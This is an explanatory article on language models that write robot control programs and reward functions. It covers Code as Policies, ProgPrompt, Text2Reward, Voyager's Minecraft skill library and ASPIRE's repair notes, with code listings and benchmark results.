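# Robot controllers and reward functions written by language models

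## Programs, rewards and neural networks as ways to control a robot

A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can control a robot by writing code. The code may be an ordinary program that reads the robot's sensors and commands its motors, or a scoring rule, called a reward function, that a separate algorithm uses to learn how the robot should move. Early examples are Code as Policies (2022) for programs and Eureka (2023) for reward functions. By 2026, these models could also run their code, inspect the failures and revise it. The main alternative is a neural network that converts camera images directly into motion, with no readable program in between.

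A policy is anything that maps a robot's observations to its next action. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of each action a given the state s of the robot and its surroundings. A policy can be a page of Python or a neural network with billions of parameters. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), sorts code written by language models by how directly it controls the motors. In its terms, an action program is itself the policy, while an objective program only defines what another policy should achieve.

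A robot arm with a two-finger gripper and a camera might be told to "put the red block on the blue block" when a red, a blue and a green block are in front of it. DeepMind ran a harder version of this task on real arms, described in *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021). The objects had many shapes, and the task was always to stack the red one on the blue one with a green one in the way. DeepMind tried both a hand-written program and neural networks.

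### The task as a controller program

A controller program is readable code that serves as the policy when it runs. For the three blocks, ten lines of Python are enough:

```python
top, base = "red block", "blue block"
while not is_on(top, base):
    open_gripper()
    move_to(find(top))
    close_gripper()
    if holding():
        lift(0.20)                        # metres
        move_to(find(base) + up(0.20))
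        move_to(find(base) + up(0.04))
        open_gripper()
```

Most of a controller program's work happens inside primitives, which are ready-made functions it can call, such as `find` and `move_to`. `find` estimates an object's position from the camera image, and `move_to` works out the joint movements that bring the gripper to a point. The designer decides how much each primitive does. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models that program robots, offers both high-level primitives that bundle several steps and the low-level functions they are built from, such as one that outlines an object in an image from a text description.

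A person can read every decision in the ten lines: the order of the steps, the 20 centimetres of clearance and the condition for trying again. The lines don't show how the primitives work. `find` is probably a trained neural network, and a reader can't tell from the program whether it would confuse the red block with a red mug. This particular task requires no new training, though somebody had to train the network inside `find`. If the goal becomes "put it on the green block", only one word in the first line has to change, and the new program works if `find` can pick out the green block. Li and colleagues give the same condition for their example, a robot that must put a coffee pot on the left burner of a stove.

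DeepMind's hand-written program was a longer version of this plan, with nine states and twelve rules for moving between them. On the real arms it succeeded in 51.2% of attempts, averaged over five sets of shapes, against 81.6% for the best neural network. With rectangular blocks the results were close, at 84.9% for the program and 88.3% for the network. Most of the gap came from awkward shapes. When the blue object had sloping sides and often needed tipping over first, the program succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and the network in 68.3%. The program deliberately ignored the shape and orientation of objects, so the comparison measures how much that omission lowered the success rate and is weak evidence about what a more careful program could do.

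### The task as a reward function

Code can also leave the movements to a learning algorithm and state only what counts as good behaviour. A reward function scores behaviour at each step. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets a policy act, usually in simulation, collects the scores, and adjusts the policy so that the expected total rises. With r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on as the rewards at successive steps, the algorithm seeks the policy that maximises

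E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over many attempts and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. A reward function for the blocks takes five lines:

```python
def reward(top, base, gripper):
    if is_on(top, base) and not holding(top): return 5
    r = 1 - tanh(5 * distance(gripper, top))
    if holding(top): r += 2 - tanh(5 * distance(top, base + up(0.04)))
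    return r
```

The function tanh maps any distance to a value from 0 to 1. The policy therefore earns up to 1 point for approaching the red block, another point for holding it, and up to 1 more for carrying it to the right spot. Roboticists call such a reward dense or shaped because it gives points for progress, while a sparse reward gives them only for the finished result. DeepMind's sparse version gave 1 when the red object's centre was more than 2.5 cm above the blue one's and less than 3 cm to the side, with the gripper open, and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to state but hard to learn from, because a policy that starts out moving at random almost never completes a stack.

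The five lines are useless without a training run. In StackCube, a standard simulated task, an arm picks up a red cube and places it onto a green one (*Responsive Noise-Relaying Diffusion Policy*, 2025). For this and other tasks in the same collection, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained each policy in *Text2Reward* in simulation for between half an hour and ten hours, depending on the task's difficulty. If a run took 30 million steps, for example, a single real robot would need about 17 days of uninterrupted motion at 20 commands a second, the rate of DeepMind's arms.

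Simulation makes this practical, particularly when the policy receives privileged state, which is exact information, such as object positions, that a real robot would have to estimate. *ManiSkill3* (2024) reports that, on one graphics card, a policy took about one minute to learn the easier task of grasping a cube and holding it at a given point when trained from exact state, and about ten minutes when trained from camera images. Lee and colleagues likewise found learning from exact state ten times faster. They first trained networks that way, then trained another network to imitate them from camera images, because exact positions were not available on the real arms.

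A person can read the reward function, but it is an imperfect guide to the behaviour that training produces. The five lines above condense a function that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues. The trained robot picked up the cube, set it on the other one, and never let go. In hindsight, the reason is easy to see in the code. Holding the cube in place earns nearly 3 points a step. Letting go earns 5, but only once the cube rests on the target by itself, and a badly timed release forfeits the points for holding and placing. Nothing in the function leads the policy gradually toward opening the gripper.

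Judging only from the video and the learning curve, the researchers told GPT-4 that the robot should release the cube. The revised function gave 5 points for a motionless cube on the target and 5 more once the gripper was off the cube. A second revision added more terms for releasing it. With this kind of feedback, success on the task could rise from zero to almost 100%, though it improved much less when the first draft was poor. DeepMind's engineers had rewarded release from the start, because the last of the five stages in their shaped reward was for raising the gripper 10 cm above the red object, which an arm can only do after letting go.

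Longer reward functions are harder to read than this one. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video2STL* that these functions mix the order of events in a task with numerical thresholds and simulator details, so a reward can train a strong policy and still be difficult to interpret or modify.

Switching to the green block takes as small an edit to the reward as to the program, since only `base` has to change. But the trained network still heads for the blue block and needs another training run, unless its designers made the target one of its inputs.

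### The task as a vision-language-action model

An end-to-end policy is a neural network that turns sensor input directly into robot actions. DeepMind's stacking network was one, and its training fixed the colours in its task. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end policy that also takes a written instruction. Google introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2. According to the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, RT-2 received an instruction and a camera image, and output a short string of numbers that encoded where to move the gripper, at what angle, and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

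A neural network controller has no task-specific code for "put the red block on the blue block". It has to learn the whole behaviour from data that someone must collect. For RT-2, people steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months, in addition to the text and images from which the underlying model had already learned. A person can read the instruction and the numbers that the network outputs, but the computation between them consists of billions of learned parameters.

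Changing the goal takes the least editing here, because only the instruction changes, but the robot sometimes fails at the new goal, and nobody can tell in advance by inspecting the network. RT-2 successfully moved a Coca-Cola can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although no robot data had included her. Li and colleagues cite a test in which one VLA, given the correct new instruction, succeeded on between 11.2% and 60.6% of changed goals, depending on the group of tasks. The usual remedy for a failure is more demonstrations and more training.

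### Reacting to sensors and rewriting the program

Execution is open-loop when the robot carries out a sequence of movements without checking what happens along the way. It is closed-loop when new observations influence the next movement. A VLA closes the loop at every new image. A program written in advance can also be closed-loop, as the ten lines above show. If the gripper misses the block, `holding()` returns false, the loop starts again, and `find` locates the red block wherever it now lies. The loop also starts again if the stack topples as the gripper opens. Without the `while` and the `if`, and with both positions looked up only once at the start, the program would be open-loop.

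DeepMind's program checked its sensors far more often, 20 times a second, and responded according to rules the engineers had set beforehand. When a grasp slipped on the way to the blue object, the arm went back to hover above the red one. If this happened after the first 100 steps of an attempt, the arm also turned the gripper at random so that the next grasp came from a different angle.

However, a fixed program can only react in ways its author foresaw, and a person or a model has to rewrite the code to change its logic. Li and colleagues describe a simulated experiment that separates the effect of rewriting from that of sensor feedback. A system called VLCP had a model write a short control function that received fresh observations at every step. The system succeeded on 3.5% of attempts across 57 tasks when the model wrote the function once per attempt, and on 35.1% when the model rewrote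 it at intervals during the attempt. Both conditions included sensor feedback, so the gain came from the rewriting and the extra model calls it took. Nobody had tested the code behind the 3.5% figure beforehand, and a program that has been debugged for hours may need far less rewriting.

A coding agent does that debugging. It is a language model that writes, runs, tests and revises code over many steps. The model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its code and returns the results, such as an error message or a picture of the gripper after a missed grasp. A coding agent can keep working while the robot operates, but this causes long pauses while the model generates its output. It can also finish before the robot starts and leave a frozen program, which no language model rewrites while it runs.

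### Why the question is open again

For decades, engineers controlled robots with explicit programs, an approach that Fu and colleagues say was weak because the programs were laborious to write and brittle. Skilled people had to break each goal into subtasks, connect perception to control, and find the ways the program could fail by trial and error, and the result often fitted one task and little else. Much of the research moved to learned policies, which acquire skills from data, including skills such as folding shirts that are very hard to code. But these policies need demonstrations, have to be retrained when the robot or its surroundings change, and have no code that a person can read. Explicit programs become more practical when a model can write them with little human effort. If a program fits only one task, an agent can write another for the next task, and it can do the trial and error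 that used to take up an engineer's time. The programs may not be good, however, and Li and colleagues argue that trustworthy evidence of what a program does is now scarce, because each test requires a simulation, a training run or time on a robot.

### Robustness, competitiveness and auditability

Robustness is success under changed conditions. Researchers measure it with perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a test task. Fu and colleagues, for instance, swapped the positions of a frying pan and a coffee pot, or changed the instruction so that the robot had to put the pan on the stove instead of the pot. Each robustness figure applies to a particular kind of change. The ten-line program, for example, should work well with a new target colour but badly with a block that has sloping sides.

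A method's competitiveness depends on how its success rate and the resources it needs compare with those of the alternatives on the same task. For example, DeepMind's hand-written program completed 43.1% of the stacks in simulation, which looks respectable next to the 46.6% that four people completed when they steered the same simulated arm with game pads. The resources to compare include demonstrations, training time, fees for model calls and minutes of waiting per attempt. A fair comparison also considers what information each method receives. DeepMind's program got exact object positions in simulation, and the task is harder for a method that works from camera images.

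Auditability is how much someone can check before or after the robot moves. An inspector can read a controller program in advance, test it, and forbid certain calls, then use a log of what each primitive returned to locate the step that went wrong. With a reward function, the inspector can read the aim, but the policy that training produces is usually a neural network, so a problem may only become visible in the robot's behavior. Xie and colleagues' robot, for example, would not let go of its cube, which was discovered only from a video. With a VLA, testers can review the recorded instruction, images and movements and count failures over many attempts, but they cannot trace a failure to a line of code. A controller program is only partly auditable when its primitives are themselves neural networks. If `find` returns the wrong block, the log will show the wrong position but not the reason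 for it.

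## How Code as Policies turned instructions into robot programs

Language models could already plan for robots in early 2022, but they mostly wrote their plans in words. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", such a planner listed three steps: pick up the can, move a bit right, put it down. The robot could follow this plan only if someone had already built a skill for moving things a bit to the right. In *Code as Policies*, a 2022 paper from Google's robotics group, Liang, Huang and colleagues had the model write Python instead. The program closed the gripper on the can, read the gripper's position, added 0.1 to one coordinate, moved there and let go. The 2026 survey *Code as Agent Harness* credits *Code as Policies* with establishing model-written Python as a form of robot policy.

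### The prompt

The model was Codex, which OpenAI had trained to continue a piece of code. Google did not train it any further. The prompt was the beginning of a Python file. It opened with import lines, which told the model what functions it could call, followed by a few examples, each consisting of an instruction written as a comment and the code that carries it out. One short prompt in the paper had a single import line and two examples. This was the second (variable names in this section's listings are shortened):

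```python
# move the purple bowl toward the left.
target = get_pos("purple bowl") + [-0.3, 0]
put_first_on_second("purple bowl", target)
```

Each new instruction was added to the end of the prompt as another comment, and Codex wrote the code below it. People had supplied the two primitive functions. `get_pos` returns an object's position, which on the real robots came from an object detector, and `put_first_on_second` picks up one object and puts it on another or at a given point. From these two examples, Codex could write code to move a block to the right, and even a `while` loop, which neither example contained. If earlier instructions and programs stayed in the prompt, a user could also say "undo the last action".

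Python did the arithmetic, often through libraries that were common in the model's training data. NumPy handles lists of coordinates, so a program can find the leftmost block with one call that returns the index of the smallest value. Shapely handles shapes such as circles and polygons. Liang and colleagues tested the benefit with 51 questions about positions, such as which block is closest to a bowl, or where to place three points on a line between two bowls. The model got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it reasoned step by step in words, and 98% when it wrote code.

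### One program, line by line

One instruction in the paper is to keep moving blocks to the right for as long as any block with an area above 0.2 is left of the red bowl. Codex wrote a program like this:

```python
names = parse_obj("blocks with area bigger than 0.2 left of the red bowl")
while len(names) > 0:
    for name in names:
        target = get_pos(name) + np.array([0.1, 0])
        put_first_on_second(name, target)
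    names = parse_obj("blocks with area bigger than 0.2 left of the red bowl")
```

The first line finds the blocks. `parse_obj` is another call to the language model rather than a primitive, and its prompt specialises in turning descriptions into object names. The second line starts a loop that ends when the list is empty. The next three lines take each block in turn, add 10 cm to its first coordinate, and call the pick-and-place primitive. The last line repeats the search, so whether the loop continues depends on where the blocks are now. This makes the program closed-loop, though only between movements. The program sets no limit on how many times the loop can repeat.

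To answer the description, `parse_obj` had the model write a second program:

```python
blocks = ["red block", "blue block"]
bowl_pos = get_pos("red bowl")
left = [b for b in blocks if get_pos(b)[0] < bowl_pos[0]]
ret_val = get_objs_bigger_than_area_th(left, 0.2)
```

The first three lines keep the blocks whose first coordinate is smaller than the bowl's. The fourth calls a function that did not exist. The prompt listed its name among the imports, but nobody had written it. Liang and colleagues dealt with such gaps through hierarchical generation. Their software searched the generated code for calls to undefined functions and sent each missing name, with its arguments, to a prompt that specialised in writing functions. If the new function called another undefined one, the software repeated the step. In this case it took two rounds:

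```python
def get_objs_bigger_than_area_th(names, th):
    return [n for n in names if get_obj_bbox_area(n) > th]

def get_obj_bbox_area(name):
    x1, y1, x2, y2 = get_obj_bbox_xyxy(name)
    return (x2 - x1) * (y2 - y1)
```

The process stopped there because `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` was an existing primitive. The prompt did not explain what the function returns, but the model correctly inferred from its name that it gives two opposite corners of a box around the object.

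A reader can find two weaknesses in this code before the robot runs it. The "area" is that of a box drawn around the block and aligned with the table's axes, so turning a square block by 45 degrees doubles its computed area. The threshold of 0.2 has no unit. Other programs in the paper use metres, and a square block of 0.2 square metres would be about 45 cm on each side, which is probably not what anyone would mean by a big block on a table.

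The system's automatic check was much narrower. It rejected code that contained import statements, special variables beginning with two underscores, or calls to Python's `exec` and `eval`, which run arbitrary text as code. These rules help protect the computer but do not restrict where the robot arm goes.

### How "faster" became a number

In another example, the model wrote a loop that moved a robot to the right at a velocity of 0.1 until it detected an apple. The next instruction was to do it again but faster, to the left, and with a banana, and the model set the velocity to −0.2, although nobody had defined "faster". Liang describes a similar case in Last Week in AI's *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, in which the prompt showed a movement of 10 cm and the model turned "a little bit" into 5 cm.

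This is useful because people give instructions in such words, and a planner that chooses from a fixed list of skills cannot act on them. Users can also see the number in the program and change it. But it is hard to say why 0.2 is right, because the model produced it as a plausible continuation of the text, without measuring the robot or the room or checking what the user wanted. "Toward the right" became 30 cm in one of the paper's programs and 10 cm in another. In the simulated tests described below, the programs scored lowest, at 38%, on a task that involved moving a block "a lot" to one side of a bowl. Other errors may have contributed, and the score also depends on which distances the testers accepted as "a lot".

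The same problem arises with the constants in a feedback controller. The model wrote one for a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. With θ as the pole's angle from the vertical and θ′ as the speed at which that angle changes, the program computed

u = k₁θ + k₂θ′

and pushed the cart to the left if u was negative and to the right otherwise. The model set both constants to 1, which worked as long as the pole started nearly upright. Liang and colleagues note that harder control problems may require tuning such constants from the results of each run, which their method did not support.

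### Tests of the generated code

Liang and colleagues made a benchmark for the paper, RoboCodeGen, that tests code writing without a robot. Models had to write 37 small functions, such as one that spaces points evenly between two ends or one that checks whether one box lies inside another. Each function was checked with human-written tests. The larger of two Codex models passed 81% when it wrote each answer in one piece and 95% with hierarchical generation. A general text model with 175 billion parameters went from 68% to 84%. The smaller Codex model improved only from 54% to 57%, so splitting a problem up seems to help mainly models that are already fairly good at writing the parts.

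On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 general programming problems, the larger model scored 45.7% without examples in the prompt, 50.6% with two ordinary, non-hierarchical examples, and 53.0% with hierarchical generation. Most of the gain therefore came from having examples, not from the hierarchy.

Controlling a robot also takes more than correct functions. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and other inputs, identifies physical grounding as the main bottleneck, because code works with discrete symbols while a robot has to handle continuous motion, contact and chance.

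### Tests on a simulated table

The main comparison used a simulated arm, ten coloured blocks and ten coloured bowls. Eight tasks were "long-horizon", with several steps, such as putting every block in the bowl of the same colour. Six were "spatial-geometric", such as placing the blocks in a diagonal line. Liang and colleagues divided the instructions, and the attributes that fill in their details, into seen and unseen sets. Seen items could appear in the prompt or in training data. The seen attributes included blue, red and "closest", and the unseen ones included pink, cyan and "farthest".

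Code as Policies compared its programs with two other methods. One was a language model that planned in words, also from a few examples. The other was CLIPort, a neural network that works from images and was trained on 30,000 demonstrations. CLIPort had no way of detecting when it had finished a task, so the researchers ran it in two ways. In one, the simulator stopped it when it succeeded, and in the other, it took ten actions and they checked the result. The table gives success rates in percent, from 50 attempts per task.

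| Attributes / instructions | Task group | CLIPort, stopped at success | CLIPort, ten actions | Planner in words | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen / seen | Long-horizon | 78.8 | 18.4 | 86.4 | 97.2 |
| Seen / seen | Spatial-geometric | 97.3 | 57.3 | – | 89.3 |
| Unseen / seen | Long-horizon | 36.8 | 8.8 | 88.0 | 97.6 |
| Unseen / seen | Spatial-geometric | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 73.3 |
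| Unseen / unseen | Long-horizon | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Unseen / unseen | Spatial-geometric | 1.3 | 0.0 | – | 62.0 |

CLIPort beat the programs only on familiar spatial tasks, and only with a stop signal from the simulator. With that signal, it still stacked blocks of unseen colours in 96% of attempts, probably because colour doesn't matter when the task is to stack every block. The programs coped with change much better than CLIPort, but their success rate over all tasks still fell from 94.3% to 88.5% with unseen attributes, and to 71.0% when the instructions were new too. Their success at picking out a block by its rank from one side fell from 98% to 60% when the attributes changed, for instance from "first" to "third".

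The natural-language planner has no scores for spatial tasks because it could not produce exact coordinates. On other tasks, it sometimes did better than the programs. For example, it put blocks into bowls of a different colour in 92% of attempts, compared with 60% for the programs, on an instruction that was new to both.

These results are good evidence that the programs coped with new wording, but weaker evidence about robots in general. A scripted detector gave the programs the objects' names and locations, which is close to privileged state, while CLIPort had to find the objects in images. The pick-and-place primitive also did all the grasping. Fu and colleagues object that such high-level primitives make it hard to separate the model's ability from the designers' help, and CaP-X later measured how much the primitives contribute. CLIPort dates from 2021, and the comparisons with VLAs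 came later.

### Demonstrations on real robots

Liang and colleagues also ran the system on three real set-ups: an arm that drew on a whiteboard, an arm with a suction gripper that moved objects on a table, and a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen. The first arm drew a 5 cm hexagon and then a line that cut it in half. Another command was to put the darkest object on the plate that held the apple. The wheeled robot had to keep driving in a square around a barstool, checking for a banana at each step, until it saw one. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show what kinds of commands the system could follow, but not how reliably. According to the *Code as Policies* website, the long pauses in the videos were mostly spent waiting for OpenAI's servers.

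Liang wrote in Last Week in AI that none of the demonstrated tasks were described in the prompts, though some came close to tasks that were. In one demonstration, the user asked the robot to imagine that the bowls were a volcano, a forest and an ocean, and then to build a tower in the forest. A copy of the tabletop prompt posted by the Hugging Face user LeroyWaa has an example in which the bowls are biomes and the robot builds a tower in the grasslands. If the demonstration used the same prompt, the model only had to adapt that example.

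### The limits in 2022

A program could respond only to what its perception functions could describe. No vision-language model of the time could identify a path as "bumpy", so no program could correct for bumpiness. Many failures on the real robots came from inaccurate detections, and one detector found blocks more reliably when the term used was "square" rather than "block". The primitives also limited what the programs could do. The language model could combine them and adjust a handful of their parameters, but it could not make the arm do anything that no primitive allowed.

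Instructions also had to be about as complex as the examples in the prompt. "Build a house with the blocks" was too different from any of them. InfoQ (2022) quotes Liang as saying that the method works best when the new command and the prompt are at "similar abstraction levels".

The system treated every instruction as feasible and could not predict whether a program would be correct. The model also received no feedback after a failure. The researchers tried using a language model to repair faulty code, but it did not always fix the mistake and sometimes changed what the function did, so they left this step out. In *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, Liang and Zeng (2022) warned that unchecked programs could cause unintended behaviour in physical hardware. They suggested limiting the primitives a program can access, but added that safe primitives may become unsafe in new combinations.

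### ProgPrompt

Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), at the University of Southern California and NVIDIA, developed a similar method, *ProgPrompt*, at the same time. Its prompt also began with import lines and ended with an unfinished Python function, such as `microwave_salmon`. A list of the objects in the room and a few complete example programs came in between. The primitives were coarser than Google's, taking object names, as in `grab('salmon')`, but no coordinates or speeds.

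ProgPrompt's programs contained assertions, which are conditions to check before an action. One program checked that the robot was close to the salmon before grabbing it. If it wasn't, the program called `find('salmon')` first. The example programs also had comments that divided each task into stages.

ProgPrompt's main test was in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with ten tasks and five runs of each. It completed 40% of the runs with Codex and 34% with GPT-3. Two methods that had GPT-3 plan in words completed none, though they met some of the conditions that made up each goal. Without comments and assertions, ProgPrompt's success rate with GPT-3 fell from 34% to 18%.

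Success varied widely between tasks. With GPT-3, the system always succeeded at throwing away an apple, which resembled one of the three examples in its prompt, throwing away a lime. It never completed five of the ten tasks, including making toast and washing a plate. Some of these failures may reflect strict scoring. The test accepted only one final state per task, so a robot that left the cooked salmon on a different surface would fail. In the journal version, *PROGPROMPT* (2023), the newer GPT-4 reached only 37%, compared with 47% for a later GPT-3 model.

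On a real arm, seven of nine attempts at simple sorting and placing tasks succeeded. One failed because of the gripper, and the other because the model misidentified a soup can as a bottle. These programs ran without assertions because the researchers could not track the real objects' state reliably enough to check them.

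## Voyager and libraries of reusable skills

In Code as Policies, the language model wrote a new program for every instruction and received no feedback on the results. In *Voyager*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 wrote programs to play the video game Minecraft and used the results to correct its code. The system saved each program that worked in a skill library, where later programs could call it.

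Minecraft has no fixed goal, but progress is cumulative. A player turns logs into planks, then uses the planks to make sticks and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds.

### How Voyager chose tasks and repaired code

GPT-4 also chose each new task, in a part of the system that Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The text prompt included the character's inventory, position, health, and nearby blocks and creatures, along with the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-4 then had to propose one new task that was interesting but not too hard. Tasks that involved building or placing things were excluded because Voyager had no visual input and could not confirm that, say, four torches were in place.

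For each task, GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript function using Mineflayer, a library for controlling a Minecraft character, and functions such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, which the researchers had written on top of Mineflayer. The prompt included five skills from the skill library, along with instructions to make each function general enough to reuse and to check the inventory rather than assume its contents.

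GPT-4 had four tries at each task, with up to three kinds of feedback between them. The first was messages from the game. When a program for making a stone shovel stopped because it was two planks short, GPT-4 added code to check for planks and collect more wood. The second was error messages. When a program failed because it tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in the game, GPT-4 switched to a wooden axe. The third came from another instance of GPT-4, the critic, which compared the task with the character's state to decide whether the program had succeeded and gave advice if it had not. Voyager stored programs that the critic judged successful. After four failures it moved on, though the curriculum could propose the task again later.

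### One skill from proposal to reuse

Worked examples in Voyager's prompts follow one skill, making a wooden pickaxe, through most of these steps. In the critic's example, the character ends up with a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The critic marks this as a failure and advises using three planks and two sticks at the table. Voyager would include this advice in GPT-4's prompt for the next try, and would add the program to the library once a pickaxe appeared in the inventory.

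When Voyager adds a program to its skill library, GPT-3.5 writes a description of up to six sentences. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager embeds this draft together with the latest game feedback and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a test with 309 samples, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2%.

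A later program, condensed here, digs for cobblestone:

```javascript
async function mineCobblestone(bot) {
  let pickaxe = findInInventory("wooden_pickaxe");
  if (!pickaxe) {
    await craftWoodenPickaxe(bot);
    pickaxe = findInInventory("wooden_pickaxe");
  }
  if (pickaxe) {
    await bot.equip(pickaxe, "hand");
    await exploreUntil(bot, new Vec3(1, -1, 1), 60, findStone);
    await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8);
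  }
}
```

The fourth line reuses the pickaxe skill, and the fifth checks the inventory again to find the new pickaxe. Another skill printed in the paper, `craftWoodenPlanks`, doesn't check the inventory a second time. If the character has no logs, the program mines one, but the variable that holds the type of log stays empty, so the program tries to make planks of an undefined type and fails. It works when the character already has a log, which is probably how it passed the critic. The critic judged the result of only one run from one inventory, and nobody tested the program with others. Some skills are also less general than the prompt required. One smelts exactly five pieces of raw iron and never checks that the character has the coal it uses as fuel.

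### Results in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three general methods for running language-model agents, which they adapted to the game. They ran each of the four methods three times, for 160 rounds of writing code per run. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs. AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25, and the other two methods never found more than five. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other methods.

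The table shows the average number of iterations needed to reach each technology level or complete each task, with the number of successful runs in brackets. For the last four rows, the researchers moved the character to a new world with an empty inventory and set tasks that Voyager had not attempted before, with a limit of 50 iterations.

| Goal | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
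|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3/3) | 7 (3/3) | 92 (3/3) | – |
| Stone tool | 11 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | – |
| Iron tool | 21 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | 135 (3/3) | – |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1/3) | (0/3) | (0/3) | – |
| Diamond pickaxe, new world | 19 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) | (0/3) | 39 (1/3) |
| Golden sword, new world | 18 (3/3) | 30 (3/3) | (0/3) | 30 (1/3) |
| Lava bucket, new world | 21 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | (0/3) | (0/3) |
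| Compass, new world | 18 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) | (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |

In the new world, the library cut the number of iterations by about a third. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without its library, while AutoGPT succeeded in only four with it, so most of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT came from its other parts. Only one run reached diamond tools, which is weak evidence that the library was necessary for them. The milestone figures for AutoGPT also need some caution, because they show all three AutoGPT runs reaching iron tools, but one of the three published item lists contains no tools.

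### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part at a time and counting the different items found. The count fell by 93% when the tasks came in random order from a list of 101 items, since many were too hard when they came up. A hand-written curriculum of ten steps towards a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's own, but the comparison is weak because that curriculum aimed at one item and the score was based on variety.

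Removing Voyager's critic reduced the number of items found by 73%. Part of this drop may have come from wasted tries, because the version without a critic used all four on every task, even if the first had worked. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Without the skill library, progress tended to level off late in the run. Removing the game messages or the error messages also lowered the count, but the paper shows these effects only as curves.

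### Agents that play from the screen

Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that had learned to play from the screen, because Voyager relied on Mineflayer and the comparison would not have been like for like. One such agent was DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that received the screen's pixels and some extra game data, and chose among basic actions. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. Another agent, VPT, learned from videos and played from pixels alone, using a keyboard and mouse.

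Voyager skipped most of the perception and movement that these agents had to learn. Its `mineBlock` primitive uses privileged state to find blocks by name within 32 blocks of the character and collect them, whether or not the character could see them. The character also kept its inventory when it died. A later result gives some idea of how hard perception and movement are. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a VLA built on Google's Gemma 3 model obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts, whereas Voyager made iron tools in all three runs. The set-ups differ too much to rank the two methods, but Voyager's success is evidence about planning and programming rather than perception and movement.

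### ASPIRE: notes on repairs for robots

A robot's failures are harder to diagnose than a shortage of planks in Minecraft, because a missed grasp can come from a wrong position estimate, a bad grip or an impossible path. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a project whose leaders include three of Voyager's authors, therefore records much more about each run. It assigns each task to a coding agent, which writes a Python program and runs it in simulation. An execution engine logs each primitive call with its inputs, outputs, status, and camera images from just before and after.

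In one household task, the robot had to drive to a radio on a table and pick it up, but it never reached the radio. The trace showed that perception had worked but the navigation calls kept returning planning errors. The agent worked out that the target position was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin that the planner keeps free to avoid collisions. It rewrote the program to try positions on other sides of the radio, and the robot then picked up the radio.

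ASPIRE stored the repair as a note rather than a finished radio program. Each note describes the symptom, when the advice applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. A later agent reads the note and writes its own code, whereas a Voyager program calls a stored function directly. ASPIRE's library also grows with experience, unlike the nine ready-made functions of CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent.

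Before a note enters the library, a second agent must use it to reproduce the success on the original task. This is a stricter test than Voyager's, in which a critic looked at one outcome. Agents debug on one set of starting layouts, and Lu and colleagues score the finished programs on others. For most tasks, they run one frozen program on 50 or 100 new layouts.

When repairs to one program stall, ASPIRE can switch to evolutionary search. In each round, the agent writes several new programs based on the three best so far and the records of their failures. The search ends when a program does well enough or the budget runs out.

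### How much ASPIRE's library contributes

The main ablation used simulated table and kitchen tasks from LIBERO-Pro, with objects moved or the goal changed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 14% of attempts when it wrote programs from 15 examples without running them. Success rose to 62% with the execution engine and to 72% when evolutionary search was added, far above the published scores of vision-language-action models (VLAs) on the same tasks. However, the version that reached 62% also used the skill library, so the 48-point gain cannot be credited to the engine alone.

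Another experiment better isolates the library's effect. Lu and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 notes from 0, 25, 50 or 90 earlier tasks, then had it write one program for each of 20 longer tasks, with no debugging. Average success rose from 4.7% to 13.7%, 21.5% and 30.5%. Without notes, the programs for 18 of the 20 tasks never succeeded, and with notes from all 90 earlier tasks, ten still never did. However, success on one task involving a stove fell from 68% with notes from 50 tasks to 26% with notes from 90. Some of the notes may have misled the model, but chance could also explain the drop, because each figure depends on a single program. In three runs with debugging, all starting from an empty library, success at opening the same drawer was 0%, 100% and 0%.

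The library seems to matter less when a strong model can debug its own programs. On ten tasks with moved objects, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6% without carrying notes between tasks and 97.0% with them. Most of the gain came from one task, pushing a plate, which rose from 14% to 88%. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% without the notes and 97.0% with them. These were separate runs rather than a controlled comparison, and differences of a few points may be noise.

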